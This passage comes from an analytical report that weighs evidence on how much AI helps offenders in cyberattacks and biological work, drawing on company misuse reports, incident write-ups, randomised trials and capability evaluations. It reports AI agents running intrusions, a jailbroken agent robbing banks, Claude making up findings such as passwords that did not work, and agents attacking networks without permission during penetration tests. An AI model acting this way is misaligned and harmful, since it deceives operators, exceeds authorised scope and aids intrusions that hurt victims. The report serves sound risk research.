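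Anthropic reports that the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 from each victim, and occasionally more, but it reports no payments. If all 17 organisations had paid within that range, he would have made between $1.3 million and $8.5 million. He may also have made nothing from ransoms. The case is good evidence of faster, larger-scale data theft, but not of higher criminal income.

### Thirty targets and a handful of intrusions

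Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. The group's operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data, while the operators approved each major step. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

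If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, each of them could handle five to ten times as much. That roughly fits Klein's estimate, in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything.

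The estimate of 80% to 90% also leaves out the work of building the software that coordinated Claude. People built that software, and Klein called this the hardest part of the whole system. As an invented example, suppose building it took 200 working days, and that attacking one organisation takes ten days by hand but one day with the software. A group attacking ten organisations would spend 210 days instead of 100, so AI would have slowed it down. With 30 organisations, it would spend 230 days instead of 300. The preparation time matters because later attackers may not have to spend it. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that anyone could download software that did much of the same coordination.

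Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions among the 30 targets. If that means five, the success rate was about 17%, but nobody knows how many of those targets a human team would have breached. CyberScoop's article opens by describing a breach of at least 30 organisations, which confuses targets with victims.

Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised the withdrawn ransomware paper, objected that the attackers' techniques were all available off the shelf and that Anthropic had published no technical traces for others to check. Klein replied that the company had shared these privately. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which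 standard tools could have done.

Easterly's question is the right one, but Anthropic has not published enough to answer it stage by stage. The use of familiar tools does not count against uplift here, because the claimed gain is in labour and someone still has to run ordinary tools. The hackers' schedule is a better reason to doubt that the AI was autonomous. They mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. An agent that needed no supervision could have worked through the night, so the operators' working day probably still limited the campaign.

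### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the stages from the exchange's own report:

| Date | What happened | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | An employee downloaded a tampered tool, which exposed who worked on the team managing Binance's wallets | None |
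| September | A second engineer downloaded malicious code after an interview for a fake job | None |
| 20 October | The attackers took control of two wallet developers' computers | An AI tool belonging to Binance |
| 29 October | They used stolen credentials to empty the wallets | None |

People blamed AI before these details were public. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported Eric Schiffer's warning on 30 October, four days before Binance released its account. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also responded to the theft by saying that AI was making hacking "so much easier" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026).

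Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thought that only the attackers' use of the victim's own AI was new. Segal said of the other steps, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, "None of it required a model". That may be true even if the attackers used one. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive their targets. However, specialists had been warning about fake job interviews for years, so the attackers already had a proven way to deceive targets without AI.

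The 20 October stage is harder to judge. The attackers already controlled one engineer's computer, so Binance's AI tool only saved them time if they could have reached the wallet developers from there by another route. Otherwise, the theft was AI-caused in the sense used here, although the AI belonged to the victim. Even then, the tool's access to other computers may have mattered more than its intelligence, in which case an ordinary administration program with the same access would have worked just as well.

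Labelling this whole theft as AI crime would add $6.3 billion to the total, about seven times all the AI-labelled losses in the FBI's figures for 2025. The attackers may have kept much less, since Binance froze about $2.85 billion in assets.

### A weak hacker with 600 break-ins

The best case from 2026 of a low-skilled offender doing something previously out of reach comes from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that broke into more than 600 devices that protect company networks, in over 55 countries, between 11 January and 18 February. The attacker relied on weak passwords and used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan each stage. In several organisations, the attacker then copied the complete database of login credentials.

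Amazon's investigators found the attacker's plans, code and notes, including notes on what went wrong, on a server that anyone could open, so they did not need an AI company's records. The attacker could follow AI's instructions but struggled when a network differed from the plan, could not repair code that failed, and gave up on well-defended targets.

These failures are good evidence of what the attacker could have done alone. Someone who can't repair a broken program probably couldn't have written a large collection of working ones. AWS thought a toolkit like this would normally come from a well-resourced development team.

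The attacker might have managed without AI by using ready-made tools, which Hughes and colleagues found more useful to beginners than AI coding assistants. Criminals were trying common passwords on exposed devices long before chatbots, and much of the software in this campaign was free. But the attacker also had to connect the separate tools, sort data from hundreds of devices and decide what to try next inside unfamiliar networks. A single-purpose script would not have helped much with those tasks, so AI probably changed both the attacker's skill and the campaign's scale. The outcome is less clear, because some organisations owned several of the 600 devices and, although the attacker seemed to be preparing for ransomware, AWS does not report that anyone paid a ransom.

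Later cases suggest that AI agents had taken over more of the technical work. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with coding agents but left serious gaps in his own security. In November, the security company SOCRadar reconstructed an attack on more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. According to *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026), the hacker typed 1,801 instructions in misspelled French over nine days, while the agent wrote the programs that broke in and copied data. The agent made up for his lack of skill, but giving it about 200 instructions a day still took much of his time.

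SOCRadar, like AWS, found its evidence on a server the attacker had left open. Careless attackers are easier to study this way and are probably less skilled than average, so these cases will make beginners look like a larger part of AI-assisted hacking than they are.

### What company records leave out

AI companies can tell from their records how quickly offenders work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a criminal group that took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found an AI system that built and ran a theft of thousands of logins in under six hours. Neither company timed the same theft without AI, so these figures don't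 show how much time AI saved.

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an offender caused with AI than they would have without it, so its investigators have to estimate the harm the offender would have caused anyway, as Klein did with the team of ten. The investigators found that the attacks were familiar, that the labour behind them had become much cheaper, and that people still chose the targets and handled the money. A person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so the AI's degree of autonomy is a poor guide to harm.

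Each company also sees only its own users. The attacker in the AWS case used at least two AI services, so no single provider would have had the full record. A state that uses its own models may not appear in any company's records. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a prominent American model, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. Companies can partly fill these gaps by comparing their findings. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described a method of attacking hotel guests' devices that Anthropic also found in the work of a Russian espionage group.

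Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases for its 2026 report and that they "aren't typical misuse". Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) avoid some of that problem in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* by using a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year. The share posing a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. However, they included only accounts with enough detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

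Better detection could in principle explain the entire rise in the higher-risk share. Suppose 600 low-risk and 300 higher-risk offenders use Claude in each half-year. In the first half-year, Anthropic documents a fifth of each group, or 120 low-risk and 60 higher-risk accounts, so 33% are higher-risk. It then improves its detection of dangerous activity and, in the second half-year, documents half of the higher-risk group but still a fifth of the low-risk group. That gives 120 low-risk and 150 higher-risk accounts, so the higher-risk share rises to 56% although the offenders have not changed.

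Guru and colleagues also found more requests for help inside networks that offenders had already entered. This suggests a real change, but better detection could also have uncovered more of these requests. Their risk score combines the offender's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. It measures how worrying a case is, and they say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

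Low figures from such a sample are equally hard to interpret. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move between computers in a victim's network, while 69% used it to develop tools. Claude may have been little help with moving between computers, or it may have refused. Offenders may also have used another company's model for this, which Anthropic could not see.

### What a single case can prove

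Despite these limits, one well-documented case can refute a claim that something cannot be done. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account, up to the end of 2025, of a forum member discovering a new software vulnerability with a language model. But Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose AI system searched for vulnerabilities even while its owners were away. The group confirmed several previously unknown ones in its own laboratory. Two of the members were undergraduates, though one had interned at a security company, so the case is weak evidence of what untrained beginners can do. It does show that by 2026 a small group could largely automate such a search.

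Averages can also miss the crimes that cause the largest losses. The Binance theft equalled 30% of all the losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025. Suppose that one attack in 10,000 costs $1 billion and the others cost $10,000 each. The rare attacks then account for 91% of all losses, yet a researcher who examines 1,000 attacks has a 90% chance of seeing none of them. If AI doubled the frequency of the rare attacks and left the others unchanged, total losses would nearly double, and the researcher would probably find no effect.

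## What have trials of AI-assisted hacking found?

A randomised trial can supply the control group that these attacks lacked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned one from RAND to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers.

### RAND's trial of chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others had a technical background. They had eight hours for three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that made up a complete attack. Half worked without AI, and the other half could use leading chatbots of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

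AI's effect on completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced the differences even if AI did nothing. With AI, the completion rate on the easiest chain was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size could easily miss it. Suppose half of the participants were novices, with about 39 novices in each group, and 30% of them completed the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect would run from a 3-point drop in the completion rate to a 39-point rise. The trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points, would be just under 40%. Reaching the conventional 80% would take about 110 novices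 in each group. The apparent difference between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors of two estimates.

A larger trial might not have helped on the harder chains. When nearly everyone fails, completion rates can't show whether a tool is useless or gets a novice most of the way through a chain. They also can't rule out a small chance of success. Even if none of the 78 or so people with AI had completed a hard chain, the true completion rate could have been about 4%, or 400 successes if 10,000 people tried.

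Partial progress is more informative. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. AI may have taught them the basics or kept them motivated. Either way, the most likely effect on crime would be that more people attempt attacks, with a smaller effect on how many succeed. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (slang for beginners who run other people's attack code) reports a similar result. In 101 attempts by 38 novices at eight tasks, those with code to assist them got nearly one step further on average than those without.

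Novices who completed a challenge in RAND's trial were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant. The comparisons also leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped slow novices finish challenges they would otherwise have abandoned, their long times would make AI look less useful than it was.

The chatbots' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore tested the models with their safeguards in place, and people with less restricted models might have gained more.

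### The same challenges with an agent

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND reported that an AI agent could solve all of the trial's challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only to get round frozen processes.

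The models were newer than those in the trial, but the researchers also ran them as agents rather than chatbots. Someone using a chatbot has to read its suggestion, type it into another program and describe the result. A novice can copy the wrong part, misread an error or fail to notice that a step has worked. Beginners on the hacking forums likewise could not tell which part of a chatbot's code had failed. An agent runs the command itself, reads any error and tries again, so the person only has to state the goal and notice when the agent gets stuck.

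Because RAND changed the models and the tool together, its two studies can't show how much each contributed. Running the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots would help separate the two effects. The extortionist who stole data from 17 organisations in 2025 already used an agent, Claude Code, so the chatbots RAND tested that year were weaker than the tool at least one criminal was using.

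The two studies used the same challenges, but the second had no novices and no control group. The people operating Claude Code were researchers, who knew that every challenge had a solution and could presumably recognise a frozen process more easily than a beginner. In at least one attack, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money and made the attack easier than starting from scratch.

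None of this could plausibly explain the whole difference. Almost no one in the trial completed the harder chains in eight hours, while the agent completed them in less than one. This is strong evidence that publicly available AI could by then carry out these attacks. Given how little the researchers contributed, it is also reasonable to infer that novices could use it to do so. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people would find Claude Code daunting to install, but point out that a chatbot can help with that.

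They also note that beginners used to need attack code written by someone more skilled, but Claude Code can write it on demand. This helps most when no ready-made script exists.

### Forty penetration testers

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people who had done this work and matched them in pairs, mainly by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while the other could not use any language model.

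All 40 participants spent eight hours attacking identical copies of a simulated company network. At first they could reach only its outer zone, and they had to break through it to reach three internal networks. Experts checked their findings and scored each from 1 to 8 points for severity. The researchers also let the agent attack the network once on its own.

| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone |
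|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached an internal network | 13 of 20 (65%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | No |
| Out-of-scope actions, total | 505 | 8 | 73 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand experiments. The difference of 50 percentage points in reaching the internal network has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 70 points, ignoring the pairing. The effect was large enough to detect with 40 people, whereas RAND could not establish a smaller effect with 157.

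The highest score came from an exceptional tester in the group without AI, who earned 30% of that group's points. Without this person, the group's mean would fall from 26.75 to about 20. The same tester might have scored even higher with AI. The group without AI also made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, 11 of them in the two most serious categories.

Testers who reached the internal network had findings on about eight systems each, with or without AI. AI mainly helped more people get in. But the three who got in without AI were probably among the strongest in their group, so AI may also have helped less able testers match their results. Twelve of the 13 who got in with AI used the same entry point. If AI also steers criminals towards the same entry points, defenders could stop many of them by closing a single one.

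The agent's own attempt is harder to interpret because it was a single run. The agent scored higher than the average for people with AI but never got inside, so the score is an imperfect proxy for a successful intrusion. Yu and colleagues take this result as a sign that people and AI together can get further than either alone. However, 7 of the 20 people with AI also failed to get inside, and an agent with their 65% success rate would fail a single attempt 35% of the time.

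How people used the agent is better evidence that they mattered. Two testers used about the same amount of AI text processing, but one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. Across the group, people who intervened more tended to score higher. Part of this correlation may exist because an attack that is going well gives a tester more decisions to make.

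AI also made testers much more likely to attack systems without permission. Fifteen of the 20 with AI did so, compared with two of those without. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505 unauthorized actions, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded these four and their partners. Sometimes the agent found a new network and started testing it without asking. This is a serious failure for a legitimate tester. Criminals aren't bound by permission, but such an agent may still cause them problems, because the extra activity gives defenders more chances to notice them.

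All the participants had experience, so the experiment is weak evidence about novices. The researchers chose a model that would rarely refuse to help, which removed an obstacle that RAND's participants faced. AI use cost roughly $7.50 per participant, about 5% of what each was paid.

### A competition between 1,078 teams

Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, has data on many more people but did not assign AI at random. In November 2025, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams supervising AI agents attempted the same 36 challenges over 72 hours. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the solve rate of the teams with AI was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams.

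Connecting an agent took effort, so the teams that did it were probably more committed than the average entrant. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. This comparison may understate AI's effect, because some teams may have solved their first challenge only because they had AI.

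The figure of 3.2 also depends on how the company averaged its results. It took the mean of the solve-rate ratios for each challenge, so a few hard challenges that human teams rarely solve can produce a large average. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 10% of the time and human teams 1%, while on another the rates are 50% and 40%. The ratios are 10 and 1.25, which average 5.6, although AI teams solve only 1.5 times as many challenges overall.

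Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. AI's advantage in speed was larger among the top 5% of teams (312%) than across all teams that solved a challenge (43%), but its advantage in solve rate was smaller among the top 5% (1.69) than across all teams (3.2).

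Even the speed figures conflict. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes AI teams as marginally slower on average, while Hack The Box calls them 43% faster by median time. A few very slow AI teams could explain the difference, since they would raise the mean without changing the median.

Rank is a poor measure of skill here because AI can change it. An average team that AI lifts into the top 5% appears in the data as an elite team. Teams near the top must also have solved similar numbers of challenges, so the ratio between them would shrink even if AI helped every team equally. The figures therefore do not establish that AI does less to increase the number of challenges skilled people can solve.

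The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, but there were eight times as many human teams, and a larger group is more likely to contain an outstanding team. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) was published in August 2026, nine months after the result its title describes. In Hack The Box's newer 2026 competition, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents. Hack The Box does not claim to know whether the agents helped these teams reach the top or strong teams were quicker to adopt them.

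### Why the results differ

The difference in tools probably explains much of the disagreement. RAND's participants had chatbots, whereas the people with large gains had agents. Hack The Box held its November 2025 competition while RAND's trial was running, so teams with agents were already doing better when chatbots were adding little that RAND could detect. Self-selection may explain part of those teams' lead, but not the gain that Yu and colleagues found among randomly assigned testers. That experiment used a newer model as well as an agent, so it cannot isolate the effect of the tool either.

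The effect of skill is harder to assess. RAND's estimates, which are imprecise, suggest that novices gain more than technical people, and Yu and colleagues tested no novices. Neither team randomly assigned agents to beginners, which would best test RAND's claim that hacking is now within beginners' reach. An agent might considerably narrow the gap between beginners and professionals. The agent working alone scored 76, nearly six times the median for experienced testers without AI, and a novice might have obtained a similar score by giving it the same instructions.

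AI appears to add nothing in a trial if the task is so easy that everyone succeeds or so hard that everyone fails. In Hack The Box's data, AI teams' advantage was 2.4 on very easy challenges, peaked at 3.9 on medium ones and fell to 3.0 on hard ones. As models improve, AI starts to make a difference on tasks that were once too hard for anyone.

### How quickly a null result ages

AISI measures this improvement with "time horizons". Its researchers estimate how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, then work out the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude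 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with ten security professionals and arrived at a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports. With any such estimate, the growth in the horizon is:

growth = 2^(months elapsed / doubling time)

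The newest chatbots in RAND's trial dated from August 2025. Nine months later, when RAND published, and 15 months later, at the start of December 2026, the horizon of the best models would have grown by these factors:

| Doubling time | After 9 months | After 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 5.7 months | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 4.7 months | 3.8 | 9.1 |

An attacker must complete every step of a chain, so steady improvement at each step can turn near-universal failure into success quite suddenly. A model that completes each step 70% of the time will complete a ten-step chain only 3% of the time. At 85% per step it will complete 20% of chains, and at 95% it will complete 60%. A trial that counts only completed chains would find almost no effect with the first model and a large one with the third. Recording each step, as RAND did with its separate questions, gives earlier warning of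 this change.

RAND finished its trial in January 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, one of the models that later solved the challenges, in February, about three months before RAND published its null result. The result was correct for the chatbots RAND had tested, but by publication it was already a poor guide to what a new offender could do.

A positive result usually stays valid longer than a negative one, because a model that helps attackers does not become less capable when a better one appears. The model can still become less useful to attackers if defenders fix the weaknesses it exploits or the company improves its safeguards.

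AISI's doubling times are uncertain. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure the best models precisely. The researchers also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Without that limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models, performance rose without a plateau as the researchers allowed more computing. A null result may therefore depend on how much computing the experimenters allowed.

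AISI also tests whether models can attack whole simulated networks without help. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. The institute then built harder simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so testing only that model would have given the false impression that AI couldn't break into the network.

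AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, so an ordinary user might not get the same help. But safeguards are much harder to maintain on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best of them four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, the same month RAND reported its results with Claude Code. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's separate hacking tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks, so it might not have completed RAND's hardest chains.

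## Why do written tests and laboratory trials disagree?

An AI agent can run the commands in a computer attack by itself, but in a biology laboratory someone usually still has to do the work by hand. Biology therefore provides the clearest comparison between a proxy outcome, such as a score on written questions, and the practical work it stands for. Researchers have tested novices on both written questions and laboratory work, using much the same AI models, and the largest studies compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check the results against crime statistics.

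In early 2024, RAND found no statistically significant difference between the biological attack plans of teams that used a chatbot and those of teams that had only the internet. OpenAI then reported that GPT-4 slightly raised biologists' and students' scores on written tasks, but the increases could have been due to chance.

### Novices on written tasks

Later models produced much larger gains on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of difficult problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, typically did one longer task each. AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

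The paper's summary describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.053. Multiplying these by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, so accuracy rose about three and a half times. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, but only ten people answered the written questions, so the study is better evidence about these questions than about novices in general.

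On several of the tests, participants had to tick every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would answer a four-statement question correctly one time in 16, or 6%. On a set of virology questions, novices scored 5% without AI, not obviously better than guessing, and 28% with it. Experts without AI, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, scored 22%.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one molecular biology test the models scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%, so participants could have nearly doubled their score by copying the models' answers. A written test like this largely measures how accurate the model's answers are and whether the person passes them on. In a laboratory, a person with the correct answer still has to do all the practical work.

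AI made no clear difference on one task, a long virology design problem. Novices with AI scored 53% and those without it 58%, a gap that chance could explain. The researchers gave the published paper behind the problem to all the participants, who then only had to interpret it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage. Other possible reasons are that the models did not have the paper, that they sometimes refused to help, and that the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions. But if Zhang and colleagues are right, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks may have come from helping novices find information, and an offender who already had the right document would gain much less.

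### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial of this kind between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

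The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to find out which methods and materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the result. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, though this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

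Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have done anything from reducing the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site calls the overall results a positive trend.

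The evidence of partial progress is stronger. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group succeeded. These results are not independent, because people had to pass the early steps to reach the later ones, so an early lead carried forward. A statistical model that accounted for this order estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. RAND's hacking trial found a similar pattern, with novices gaining most at the start.

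Experts had expected much more. Specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) forecast that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. That 2.25-fold gain is still inside the trial's interval. The forecasters' clearest mistake was underestimating how hard the work would be, with or without AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's result and each other's estimates. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. They evidently expected other obstacles to stop many people with the laboratory skills.

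*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten novices attempted a three-day laboratory procedure. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, the ChatGPT group would still lead by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so some of the later successes depended partly on that help.

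The Los Alamos team distinguish "real uplift", a gain in what someone can do in the laboratory, from a gain in knowledge. An earlier version of their study showed why the two can differ, as ChatGPT often told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment did not have.

### The gap on a common scale

The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied both kinds of task. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (a set of step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet. The institute tested some of the AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check its scoring. Writing a protocol is similar to the planning that Active Site's participants had to do before they could start work.

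The Active Site results can be converted to odds ratios using the numbers of people who succeeded and failed:

| Outcome | Odds ratio, AI v. internet alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Solving biology problems on a computer | 4.2 | 2.6–6.9 |
| Writing a feasible protocol | 4.7 | 2.8–7.9 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 1.8 | 0.9–3.5 |
| Completing the three core laboratory tasks | 0.8 | 0.2–3.0 |

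The laboratory estimates are lower, but their intervals overlap with those for written work. Part of the disagreement may therefore be chance.

A real gain in planning can also be hard to see in the final result. Suppose 20% of novices can write a feasible protocol without AI. Multiplying their odds by 4.7 raises this to 54%. If one in ten of those with a feasible protocol then manages the practical work, 2% of novices succeed without AI and 5.4% with it. In a trial the size of Active Site's, one or two people would succeed in the group without AI and about four in the group with it. The gap would be smaller still if people who needed AI to write the protocol were also worse at carrying it out.

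The UK AI Security Institute says that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rates or comparison group. Heavier use could also be partly a result of success, as with the penetration testers who intervened more often. In Active Site's trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they grew cells.

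### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Many people took Active Site's result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026), a later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks, partly contradicts this. The researchers, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, looked at one task in which participants had to choose their materials before doing anything by hand. AI should have been able to help with that choice.

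The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested a 21% success rate in the practical work. But many of the 56 had requested several options, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given incorrect advice about which option to use.

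If all 60 people who requested any materials had planned correctly, and had then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as actually did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Even so, some of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a failure to get good advice, which better models can fix.

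Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests hide this problem because experts write the questions, using technical terms that a novice might not know. The tests therefore overestimate how much a beginner gains from AI. The trial's participants may also have used AI poorly. In an essay published by the AI testing organisation METR (2026), a co-author of the trial notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture can help a model work out what has gone wrong. The trial may therefore underestimate what people with more practice could do.

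### Attack plans that nobody carried out

Written work does not always show a large gain from AI. In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights reported a study of 527 teams who wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same number for teams and participants, so most or all of the teams were probably one person. Some teams used only the internet, some used an unreleased AI model from the start, and others wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI on a second day.

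Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. Gupta and colleagues called an uplift "material" only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the limits in a repeat test.

Plans may have improved without meeting this demanding rule. The non-scientific parts of chemical plans, for example, improved somewhat when participants revised them with AI. But nobody revised a plan without AI, so part of any improvement on the second day could have come from the extra time.

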